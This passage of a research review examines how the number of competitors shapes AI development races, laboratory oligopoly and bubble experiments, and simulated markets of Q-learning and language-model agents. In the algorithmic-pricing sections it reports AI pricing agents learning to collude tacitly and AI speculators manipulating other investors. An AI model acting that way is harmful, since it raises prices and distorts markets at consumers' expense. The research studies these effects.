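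The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, but rises to 17% with ten because more rivals also lead stronger teams to cut corners. In this model, an extra team makes the race safer only when the risk is already low, and adding enough teams always reverses the effect.

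The danger can't grow without limit here either, since safety can't fall below zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by repeatedly reducing their precautions slightly in response to one another. But they calculate only the equilibrium itself, not how quickly teams would reach it or whether they would overshoot it.

### Later models of AI races

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In his model, each player chooses how far to relax the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance in a contest like the lottery above, but they may also cross an unknown threshold and cause a catastrophe for everyone. Two players are more dangerous than one, but adding more players beyond two tends to make the outcome safer.

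Let *v* be the value of winning, measured against a catastrophe that costs 1. With *N* players, the pressure to relax the restrictions a little further is proportional to

*α*(*N* − 1)*v* / [*N*(*N* + *v*)]

If the prize is worth a tenth as much to each player as avoiding the catastrophe (*v* = 0.1) and *α* is 1, the pressure is 0.024 with two players, 0.016 with five and 0.009 with ten. The pressure is highest with two players whenever *v* is below 1, but with four when *v* is 10. Polborn's result therefore holds for players who care more about avoiding the catastrophe than about winning.

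In Armstrong's race, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, so a team with nine rivals mostly ignores the risk it adds. In Polborn's model, the least cautious player endangers everyone whether or not it wins, so a player who is slightly less cautious than the rest bears the full extra risk however many rivals it has. The gain in its chance of winning, however, shrinks as the group grows.

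Polborn also finds that only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of restriction can last, because the others match whatever it does. His comparison of group sizes holds that player's preferences fixed. But in practice, a single newcomer may be more reckless than anyone already in the race, and this could outweigh the calming effect of a larger group.

Polborn and two co-authors later found that more competitors do increase the danger in a model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*). UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, reports that each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter, which speeds up development and raises the risk of catastrophe.

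When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of success has become negative. A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives racing at a negative expected value with only two players, so this behavior doesn't always require many firms.

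Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that the effect of adding a lab depends on what stays fixed. If the industry's total risk at a given research effort stays the same, each lab's share of that risk shrinks as labs join, and every lab races harder. If each lab instead brings its own fixed risk, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

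In Gan's main example, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that speed.

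Two firms can be enough to produce the worst outcome. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leader has gone. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race ends by the point where the proportional increase in profit from going further no longer exceeds the risk. A firm left alone at that point would want to stop, so either firm can end the race by stopping first.

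Both firms may race forever, making disaster certain, if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped or if each strongly suspects that the other is a type that never stops. Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous concerns knowing how capable rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's finding concerns knowing whether rivals have stopped, so the two don't conflict. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that a longer delay between building a system and releasing it makes a slower pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

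Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument about stopping works for any number of firms, but the stopping point can still change with that number. In their leading example, the firms' profits are shares of a prize. If the example is extended to *n* equal firms, the risk a firm will accept at any given level of technology is proportional to 1 − 1/*n*, the share of the prize its rivals hold. That share is one half for two firms, four-fifths for five and nine-tenths for ten. As in the lottery contest, going from one firm to two matters at least as much as adding any number of further firms.

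The danger depends on how similar the developers are as well as how many there are. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms are more likely to rush out unsafe AI when their technologies are more alike. They also found that a firm may instead wait so that it can learn from a rival's experience.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) replaced the firms in a simplified AI race with language models. In each round, every player chose between safe development and a faster, riskier option. GPT-5-nano chose the risky option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. The difference between the two models was much larger than any difference between group sizes.

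Pham and colleagues warn that these figures don't isolate the effect of group size, because the payoffs also changed. Larger groups had less to gain from developing safely. In the game, the players share a market worth 4 points a round, and safe development costs each player 1 point. If everyone develops safely, each player earns a third of a point per round in a group of three, breaks even in a group of four, and loses a fifth of a point in a group of five.

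## Laboratory experiments with people in small and large groups

Pham and colleagues couldn't separate their language models' reactions to group size from their reactions to the payoffs that changed with it. Records of real markets have the same problem. In a laboratory, researchers set the rules, so they can randomly assign people to groups of different sizes and calculate in advance what competition should produce. Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, names the lack of a competitive benchmark like this as one reason tacit collusion is so hard to identify outside the laboratory.

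### Escalation in pairs

In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers. A motor started each exchange by pressing on one person's left index finger with 0.25 newtons of force, about the weight of 25 grams. Each turn lasted three seconds, and the person pressed through a sensor that measured the force. Each person was told to return exactly the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

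The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn, which multiplied it by about 1.9 over each round of two turns. Eight increases of 38% would raise a force of 0.25 newtons to 3.3 newtons, which roughly fits the average rise of 3.2 newtons that the sensors recorded.

Nobody in the experiment had a motive to escalate. Shergill and colleagues propose that people escalated because the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and dampens them, so their own push feels weaker to them than the same push from outside. They tested this on twelve other people, one at a time. These people pressed too hard when they tried to reproduce a force by pressing on their own finger, but were much more accurate when they controlled the force with a joystick, which breaks the usual link between movement and sensation.

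The researchers estimated the reduction at about half. A reduction of exactly half would double the force every turn, but the pairs escalated more slowly than that.

Programs can also measure their own actions and other agents' actions on different scales. Suppose two pricing programs are each instructed to match the other's price, but each reads its rival's price with a 20% sales tax included and sets its own price before tax. Every turn then adds 20%, so the loop gain over a full round of two turns is 1.44.

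### Two, three and four sellers

In most laboratory experiments on the number of agents, participants act as sellers in a Cournot market and face the same rivals every round. They collude by producing less to keep the price up.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones that used the same design for groups of two, three, four and five sellers. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the equilibrium output. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the equilibrium output or more.

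Later work broadly confirms this. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (2018), Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr combined a statistical analysis of published experiments with two experiments of their own, which had 368 participants in total. Collusion fell when the number of sellers rose from two to three, and again when it rose from three to four. The second drop is less certain, because Horstmann had concluded in his thesis two years earlier, also from a meta-analysis and two experiments, that markets with three and four sellers were equally competitive.

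But adding a seller to a standard Cournot market also changes what each seller can gain by colluding or cheating. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) separated the effect of these incentives from the effect of the number of sellers. In their standard markets, the price was 81 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In their adjusted markets, each seller's price depended on its own output and on three times the *average* output of its rivals. The equilibrium output, the profit from colluding and the temptation to cheat were then the same for two, three and four sellers.

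The table gives averages over twenty rounds. The last column shows the number of rounds in which a seller's output was closer to the collusive level than to the equilibrium.

| Design | Sellers | Output relative to equilibrium | Profit (386 in equilibrium) | Collusive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1.02 | 340 | 5.2 |
| Standard | 4 | 1.30 | 230 | 5.1 |
| Adjusted | 2 | 0.98 | 387 | 5.8 |
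| Adjusted | 3 | 0.99 | 371 | 4.1 |
| Adjusted | 4 | 1.00 | 372 | 3.0 |

In the standard design, four sellers overproduced by 30% and earned 40% less than they would have in equilibrium. In the adjusted design, the number of sellers had no significant effect on average output or profit. The two designs differ in the same way as nations that respond to the sum of their rivals' arms and nations that respond to the average.

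In the two rows for four sellers, the payoff formula was identical but the menu of outputs differed. Standard sellers could choose any output from 0 to 50, while adjusted sellers could choose only from 8 to 24 and saw the options under different labels. The equilibrium for four sellers is 16, well below the middle of the longer menu, so someone choosing at random from it would overproduce by more than half on average. For two sellers the equilibrium is about 27, near the middle, so random choices would average close to it. Some of the effect that earlier experiments attributed to the number of sellers may therefore have come from careless choices on a menu that wasn't centered on the equilibrium. The overproduction also shrank to 23% by the final rounds, so it wasn't runaway feedback.

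Group size did affect the spread of choices in the adjusted markets. Pairs made more collusive choices than groups of four, but also more extreme choices in the other direction, and these offset each other in the average. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's explanation is that the average output of three rivals varies less than the output of one, so an extreme reply is less often the most profitable. This gives some support to the idea that larger groups dampen individual errors.

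The labels on the output options affected average output more than the number of sellers did. The adjusted menu labeled the options 0 to 16, and half the participants saw the scale reversed. People tended to pick 10, which meant a high output on one scale and a low output on the other. Reversing the scale shifted average output by about 9% of the equilibrium level, while going from two sellers to four shifted it by about 2%.

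In experiments on other games, equalising the incentives does not always remove the effect of group size. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite a public goods experiment by Isaac and Walker in which groups of ten contributed less than groups of four, but not when the experimenters held each player's return on a contributed token constant. Martínez-Martínez and Normann equalised the patience that cooperation required and still found less cooperation in larger groups. Incentives can be equalised in several ways, and a design that holds one aspect of them constant may let another vary.

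Communication also weakens the effect of group size. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) compared groups of two, four and six sellers, with and without written messages. Pairs colluded more easily than larger groups when sellers couldn't exchange messages, but the number of sellers made no significant difference when they could. The larger groups therefore gained the most from communicating, which fits the fairly large cartels in Davies and Olczak's sample.

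### Forecasts that move the price

Expectations about a price can also move it, either toward what people expect or away from it. Investors who expect a share price to rise buy shares, which pushes the price up. When pig farmers expect a high price, they raise more pigs, and the larger supply lowers the price.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, compared the two directly. They divided 78 people into thirteen groups of six. Each person predicted the next price for fifty periods and earned more for accurate predictions. A computer then calculated the price *p* from the group's average forecast *F*, plus a small random shock. Six groups had the pig farmers' kind of market, where forecasts push the price the other way:

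*p* = (20/21)(123 − *F*)

The other seven had the investors' kind, where forecasts pull the price along:

*p* = (20/21)(*F* + 3)

The equilibrium price is 60 in both markets. If the average forecast is one unit above that, the price is about 0.95 below it in the pig market and about 0.95 above it in the share market. The two markets have the same group size and strength of response, and differ only in the sign of the response.

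In the pig markets, prices jumped around at the start and then settled close to 60, usually before the tenth period. In the share markets, participants agreed with one another almost at once, but usually on a price other than 60. The price drifted slowly above and below 60. These swings shrank in most groups, but a few groups showed no clear sign of settling. Participants earned close to the maximum in both kinds of market, and their forecasts were good even when the price they jointly produced was wrong.

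To see why the sign matters so much, suppose everyone moves their forecast halfway towards the last price. In the pig market, this removes about 98% of the error in one period, because the forecast and the price are wrong in opposite directions. It removes only about 2% in the share market, where they are wrong in the same direction by nearly the same amount.

If everyone in the pig market expected the last price change to repeat, errors would more than double every period, and people would soon drop the rule. In the share market, the same rule produces gentle waves nearly thirty periods long, and following the trend appears to forecast prices well. The waves slowly die out if people expect the next change to be less than 1.05 times the last one, and grow if they expect more. A slight change in how strongly its members extrapolate can therefore move a group of six from damping to runaway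 feedback.

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009) concludes from an experiment that large fluctuations and persistent deviations from the equilibrium price are likely in markets with positive feedback.

### Bubbles in groups of a hundred

One person's wild forecast hardly disturbed the pig markets but could set off or enlarge swings in the share markets. A single forecast that is 600 too high raises the average by 100 in a group of six, but by only 6 in a group of a hundred. So it was reasonable to suspect that laboratory bubbles came from one odd participant in a small group and would disappear in larger groups.

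Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2020), in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, ran seven markets with 21 to 32 people each. Six of the markets had several large bubbles, which formed faster than in earlier experiments with smaller groups.

In *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, Kopányi-Peuker, Hommes and Sonnemans (2021) tested groups of up to about a hundred people by linking laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. They also ran groups of six under the same rules, so their comparison doesn't depend on older experiments. Participants forecast the price of an asset two periods ahead. The asset was worth 66, and a higher average forecast again led to a higher price.

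| Price over fifty periods | Groups of 6 | Groups of 92 to 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, or small swings around 66 | 5 | 3 |
| Bubble peaking at about three to four times 66 | 6 | 1 |
| Bubble peaking at more than ten times 66 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 6 |

Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues conclude that group size made no difference to bubbles. Their results show that a large group doesn't prevent bubbles, but six large groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect of size in either direction. The largest bubbles ended when forecasts reached 1,000, a limit that participants discovered only when they tried to exceed it, so nobody knows how high prices would have gone without it.

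Averaging reduces errors only if they are independent. If each forecast is typically off by 10 and the errors are independent, the average of six forecasts is off by about 4 and the average of a hundred by about 1. But if everybody looks at the same rising chart and adds 10 for the trend, the average is 10 too high in a group of any size. In the large groups, forecasts differed widely at first but quickly converged, often on a price other than 66, so a hundred people who had never met behaved much like a hundred copies of one program. Small random shocks started a rise, and trend-following kept it going.

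The researchers also tried to break the bubbles. Whenever the price exceeded three times the asset's value, each participant had a one-in-four chance of seeing a message saying that experts considered the market overvalued. Those who saw it raised their forecasts by less than those who didn't. The messages ended the bubble before it reached the limit in six of the eight small groups that had a bubble, but in only one of three large groups. Perhaps a large group that has settled on a trend is harder to sway, as the researchers had thought possible beforehand, but three cases are too few to tell.

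### From people to programs

A market's payoffs are the same for people and programs. If trend-following is profitable for students in a rising market, it should be profitable for a program, and a learning agent may well find it. But programs may not share people's liking for the number 10 or their tendency to feel their own push as weaker than it is. Programs also don't get tired or bored, and they can play far more rounds than people can in an afternoon.

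The number of rounds matters a great deal. Friedman, Huck and colleagues had groups of two and three sellers play 1,200 rounds. For the first fifty, the sellers competed fiercely, as in earlier, shorter experiments. Then output began to fall. It often reached the equilibrium level after about a hundred rounds and kept falling, until pairs were colluding almost fully and groups of three had moved much of the way toward full collusion. A program that changed its price every minute would play 1,200 rounds in twenty hours.

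Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment with two and four sellers. The pairs again came to collude, but no group of four did so permanently, and average output in those groups stayed above the equilibrium even after 1,200 rounds. So among people, the gap between two sellers and four grows with more time.

The evidence on speed is less clear. The theory of price wars implies that collusion is easier when rivals can respond quickly. Horstmann expected to find this when he compared markets where sellers chose in rounds with markets where they could change their choice at any time. His 240 participants set either prices or quantities. In the table, 0% is the equilibrium of a single round and 100% is full collusion.

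| Timing | Sellers choose | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In rounds | Prices | 86% | 66% |
| In rounds | Quantities | 67% | 47% |
| At any moment | Prices | 77% | 56% |
| At any moment | Quantities | 84% | 42% |

Collusion was lower with three sellers than with two in every comparison. Contrary to what Horstmann expected, it was also lower overall when sellers could move at any moment, although pairs choosing quantities were an exception. People may be unable to take advantage of instant reactions, but a program that checks its rivals several times a second can, so the timing result is a poor guide to what programs would do.

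A few experimenters have put people and pricing programs in the same market. Normann and Sternberg (2023), in *Human-algorithm interaction*, replaced one human seller with a program that followed a version of tit-for-tat for several players. With three sellers, prices were significantly higher than in markets with only people, but with four there was no significant difference. The program helped to keep prices up, but the seller using it earned less than its human rivals. Telling people that a program was present did not significantly change how much they colluded.

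In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2021) had programs learn on their own to set prices in a simulated market, then placed them among people in the same market. With two sellers, prices stayed level or rose as programs replaced people. With three, the programs weakened competition only when they were in the majority and the human sellers were inexperienced.

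## Simulated markets of pricing and trading algorithms

When every seller in a market is a program, researchers can switch off the learning and examine what each seller would do in every situation, which they can't do with people.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Most simulated sellers use Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. Each entry estimates what the seller will earn from then on if it charges that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

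new entry = (1 − *α*) × old entry + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best entry in the next row)

Here *α* is the learning rate and *δ* is the weight on the future. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95 and the old entry is 5. If the seller earns 0.3 and the best entry in its new situation is 6, the entry rises to 5.15. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry in its row, but sometimes it picks a price at random to learn about the alternatives.

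In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in groups of two, three and four. Each program had fifteen prices to choose from and a memory of only the last period's prices, and it chose at random less often over time. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no information about demand, yet they learned to charge well above the competitive price.

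| Sellers | Entries in each seller's table | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Profit above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 85% | 44% |
| 3 | 50,625 | 64% | 69% |
| 4 | 759,375 | 56% | 82% |

In the third column, 0% is the competitive equilibrium and 100% is full collusion. The values in the last column, calculated from their demand formula, rise with the number of sellers because competitive profits are lower when there are more sellers. Four sellers achieve a smaller share of the possible gain than two do, but the possible gain is larger.

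The fall from 85% to 64% also combines two effects. A third seller makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes each table fifteen times as large, so the programs try each entry less often. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore for longer, and lowered their learning rate to match, the figure rose to about 75%, so roughly half of the drop came from the difficulty of learning with larger tables.

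To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one of two sellers to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller then cut its own price by about 13%, whatever the size of the first cut. In most cases the price war ended within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's long-run profit by 3–4% on average. With three or four sellers, price wars tended to be longer and harsher.

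When one seller cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, the other responded with a cut almost six times as large. The size of the response hardly depended on the size of the first cut, and prices soon began to climb. They would have collapsed if each later response had been six times the one before. In 92% of the two-seller sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from any starting point. A strong first reaction therefore doesn't prove that feedback is running away.

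But these sellers couldn't have repeated the booksellers' spiral, because the highest price either seller in a pair could set was only about 2% above the monopoly price.

### Price cycles and more sellers

About 36% of Calvano's two-seller sessions ended in a price cycle, most often between two sets of prices. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) studied two programs that took turns setting prices. They settled on a constant high price when there were few possible prices, but increasingly ended in cycles as the number of possible prices grew. These cycles still earned them more than competition would have.

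In an Edgeworth cycle, two sellers undercut each other in small steps until one jumps back to a high price, the other follows, and the undercutting starts again. Klein's model always had two sellers, so the change from steady prices to cycles came from the number of prices they could choose. Ballestero extended Klein's model in *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* and found that price wars became the only pattern when the market was uncertain enough.

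*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a version of Calvano's market with up to ten firms. The programs learned to collude faster than Calvano's but earned slightly less. Profits fell quickly as the number of firms increased, but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten.

### High prices from unfinished learning

A seller may keep its price high because it expects rivals to retaliate against a cut, or because it hasn't discovered that a lower price would be more profitable. The patience condition for collusion, which becomes stricter as the number of sellers grows, applies only in the first case.

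Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano's environment and then switched off their learning. A price cut provoked the same brief price war as before. But in 960 pairs, forcing one program to raise its price to the monopoly level also provoked a price war, even though the rise would have helped its rival. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same final price or cycle from every possible combination of prices, so their recovery after a cut isn't evidence that they were responding to cheating.

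Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way to exploit each program's partner. The single price cut that Calvano and colleagues tested usually lost money, but the best strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average. On this evidence, the programs kept prices high because they had never learned that strategy, and the threat of a price war would not have deterred a seller that had learned it. Calvano and colleagues had reported that both sellers responded optimally to each other in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute that figure, but in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs in their own sample, at least one program could have done better.

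They then matched each program with one from another training run. The average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so most of the coordination depended on the two programs having trained together. Adding a seller to such a market might therefore lower prices simply because the others had not trained with it, even if adding one that had trained with them would have made little difference.

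Other critics examined how the programs learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Asker and colleagues found short-sighted sellers reached competitive prices once they updated their estimates for every price they could have charged, not just the one they charged. Hansen and colleagues got high prices from simpler programs that could not punish rivals. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they explored enough.

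More exploration doesn't always lower prices. Calvano's three sellers colluded more when they explored for longer, but their random choices eventually faded away. A seller that keeps choosing at random will keep disrupting any pattern its rivals have settled into.

Another objection, made in *Artificial Collusion*, is that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria to matter to a firm. With mid-range settings, Calvano's pairs needed 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour stopped changing, which is about nineteen months at one price change a minute and more than 2,300 years at one a day. The objection is weaker against newer programs. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced programs facing a single rival sometimes learned to collude much faster, with each replying optimally to the other.

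### Language models as sellers

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) first tested seven conventional learning rules in every possible pairing, in a market where the cheaper seller won all the customers. Of the 21 pairings that left out a rule called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price within 10 million periods. UCB favours prices whose payoff is still uncertain, and two sellers using it stayed near the highest price allowed. When both sellers could calculate what every other price would have earned, they came near the competitive price within 10,000 periods. This fits the view that incomplete information about alternatives keeps prices high.

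Language models then acted as sellers, again in pairs. Models that saw the full price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that saw only summaries and updated their pricing every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. When sellers with different set-ups met, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, so prices kept moving. All these markets had two sellers, so the number of agents can't explain the differences.

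In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) kept the number of sellers at four and varied which language models they ran on. The sellers couldn't communicate, and each saw the last twenty rounds of prices and its own short notes. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers captured 24%. Four copies of GPT-5-nano gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

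Markets with four GPT-5-nano sellers never settled, and neither did any four-seller market with two of them. Mixing models didn't reduce collusion in general, although markets with one seller per model were less collusive than the average market of identical sellers. Lee used the providers' cheapest models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, so stronger models might behave differently.

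### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

As with the laboratory forecasts, averaging removes only the independent part of traders' errors. To see how much remains, suppose each of *n* traders makes errors with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The sum of the errors has variance *n* from the individual traders, plus *r* for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

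[*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*² = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

The second term shrinks toward zero as more traders join, but the first doesn't change. The table gives the typical swing in the average, which is the square root of this variance, as a percentage of one trader's swing.

| Traders | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 61% | 84% |
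| 100 | 10% | 33% | 55% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 32% | 55% | 82% |

When the correlation *r* between traders' errors is 0.3, a hundred traders average out those errors almost as well as ten thousand. Adding more traders never makes the group better at this than about 1/*r*, or 3.3, independent traders.

Correlations among language models can be much higher. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, across four model families. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than a single copy's 70.2%.

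Using different models helps only partly. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. After they removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. As they increased the number of models in the average from two to eight, the variance followed the formula above towards a floor of about 0.010. More capable models agreed more with one another, but sharing a provider made no significant difference.

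Agreement can also help a market. Ross and colleagues varied the share of language models, from none to all, in a market whose other traders bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, a larger share kept the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then showed every trader commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error grew to between five and seven times the baseline.

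The averaging formula gives the size of a shared error, but it contains no feedback, so it can't show whether anyone will respond in a way that makes the error grow.

### Selling at the same moment

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) includes that response in a simulation of AI advisers that manage people's investments. One provider accounts for about 80% of chatbot use, and models from different providers also agree to some extent. Kohli calculates that the advisers' opinions therefore vary like those of about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Dividing the clients evenly among a very large number of providers would raise this "monoculture floor" to only about 3.5.

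Automatic safety rules, not this similarity, caused the market-wide selling in the simulation. One rule reduced an account's holdings when prices became more volatile, and another halved them after a loss of more than 15%. The program checked every account daily, so many sold at the same time. The advisers' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, so a shared opinion crowded them into the same shares without pulling down the whole market.

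For a simplified version of this market, Kohli gives the loop gain as

*κ* = *πελα*/*D*

Here *α* is the AI accounts' share of the market, and *π* is the fraction of that money under a safety rule. Accounts following the rule sell *ε* units for each unit that prices fall, and each unit sold lowers prices by *λ*/*D*. When the loop gain *κ* is below 1, an initial fall eventually grows to 1/(1 − *κ*) times its size, so it doubles at a gain of 0.5 and grows fivefold at 0.8. At a gain of 1 or above, the fall has no limit.

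The number of accounts doesn't appear in this formula, so ten large accounts and ten million small ones have the same loop gain if they manage the same total amount under the same rules. Adding accounts raises the loop gain only if they bring more money under those rules.

In the full simulation, prices respond less than proportionally to large sales. Four times as much selling causes about twice the price fall, so cascades weaken as they grow. Kohli varied the AI accounts' share of the market, not the number of accounts, and found no runaway selling at any share between 1% and 15%. In the worst 1% of cases, the five-day fall these accounts caused rose from 0.62% at the smallest share to 2.16% at the largest.

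The estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, even when prices fell in proportion to sales, every account followed a safety rule, and AI accounts held 20% of the market. A gain of that size would enlarge a fall by about 6%. If the estimate is right, the damage came mostly from many accounts selling at once rather than from sales triggering more sales.

Kohli compared daily checks with monthly reviews on staggered dates, using the same opinions. The severe falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with daily checks and immediate trading. Combining more varied safety rules, slower trading and a limit on selling reduced the severe falls by 63%, while dividing clients among more providers changed them by only 0.2%.

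Diversity among providers did help when one of them made a mistake. False information lowered the market by about 1.05% when it reached a provider with 80% of the clients, compared with 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers.

Kohli also added AI accounts to records of past crashes. With a 10% share of the market, they made the 2020 fall about 8.6 percentage points deeper. But they made the 2008 fall about 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the lowest point. The same rules can therefore deepen a fast crash and soften a slow one. These results come from one researcher's model and depend on its assumptions about how quickly buyers return.

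### Fund runs and trend-followers

Investors in a fund may withdraw because they expect others to do so. If the fund has to sell assets quickly at low prices, those who stay bear much of the loss, so leaving first can be sensible even if the fund was sound.

European Central Bank economists Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti simulated such withdrawals in *Ex Machina* (2026). According to the newspaper Mint, their Q-learning agents tended to all stay or all leave, and leaned towards leaving even when the fund's condition didn't justify it. Language-model agents didn't rush to leave unnecessarily, but their predictions of what the others would do differed. Some left while others stayed, which made total withdrawals less predictable.

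This comparison is between kinds of agent, not group sizes. If Q-learning agents all leave together, adding more of them won't weaken the run. A difference in tasks may explain why the language models disagreed here but traded alike in Ross's study. Ross's models had to judge what an asset was worth, while the fund's investors also had to guess what the others would do, and small differences in those guesses can change a decision.

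A few agents can also exploit a crowd's reactions. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who respond to rising prices by buying and to falling prices by selling. A small group of speculators could, for instance, buy enough to start a rise and then sell to the investors who continued it. How far the price went would depend more on how much money those investors had and how strongly they reacted than on the number of speculators.

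### Turbulence that fades in a large crowd

Some older market models become less turbulent as traders are added. Real share prices alternate between calm and turbulent periods, a pattern economists call volatility clustering, and large jumps are more common than a bell curve would predict. Many simulations reproduced these features with a limited number of traders. In *Finite-size effects in Monte Carlo simulations of two stock market models* (1999), Egenter, Lux and Stauffer examined what happens when there are more traders.

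*Imitation and contrarian behavior*, which reviews this research, reports that as the number of traders goes to infinity, prices oscillate almost periodically and no longer resemble real prices. In a separate model by Farmer, a few hundred investors were enough to produce bursts of turbulence. In the Genoa simulated market described in *Agent-based simulation of a financial market*, volatility clustering likewise tended to disappear when the number of traders was very large.

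Averaging explains part of this, because in a large crowd the traders' individual differences cancel out and only what they have in common remains. The market becomes calm if they share a tendency to return to a sensible price, but if they share a rule that makes prices swing, the swings remain and become more regular. This would explain why adding traders can remove irregular turbulence without making a market stable, and why laboratory groups of a hundred people still produced bubbles.

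*Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* (2008) studies traders who switch between strategies, partly by copying one another. In the simplest version of the model, the typical time the crowd takes to switch from one strategy to another is proportional to the number of traders. If fifty traders took a month, five thousand would take more than eight years. A very large crowd therefore seems to stay with one strategy, while a very small one switches too often to produce distinct calm and turbulent periods. The model produces realistic turbulence only when the number of traders is within a certain range, which depends on the period over which researchers measure the turbulence.

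The size of price movements depends on how many traders are active at the time, rather than how many are in the market. In *A microsimulation of traders activity in the stock market*, each trader acts only when a signal exceeds a threshold. With many active traders, price changes follow a bell curve. But the threshold rises after a large price increase, and few traders may remain active. Their individual errors then no longer cancel out, so large price movements can return even if the total number of traders hasn't changed.

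Alfi, Cristelli and colleagues (2008), in *Mechanisms of Self-Organization and Finite Size Effects*, simulated traders who entered and left a market according to the price movements they saw. Few traders stayed in a very calm market, while price movement attracted speculators. The number of traders moved from different starting points towards the limited range in which turbulence occurs. Because turbulence partly determines the number of traders in such a market, a simple comparison of crowded and quiet markets can't show what adding traders would do.

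## Experiments with language-model agents

In the simulated markets, language models could do little except set a price, trade an asset or leave a fund. In other experiments, they threatened each other with nuclear weapons, exchanged messages for days or tried to agree on a word. Most of these experiments kept the number of agents fixed, so they show what a pair or a group of eight can do, but not what adding an agent would change.

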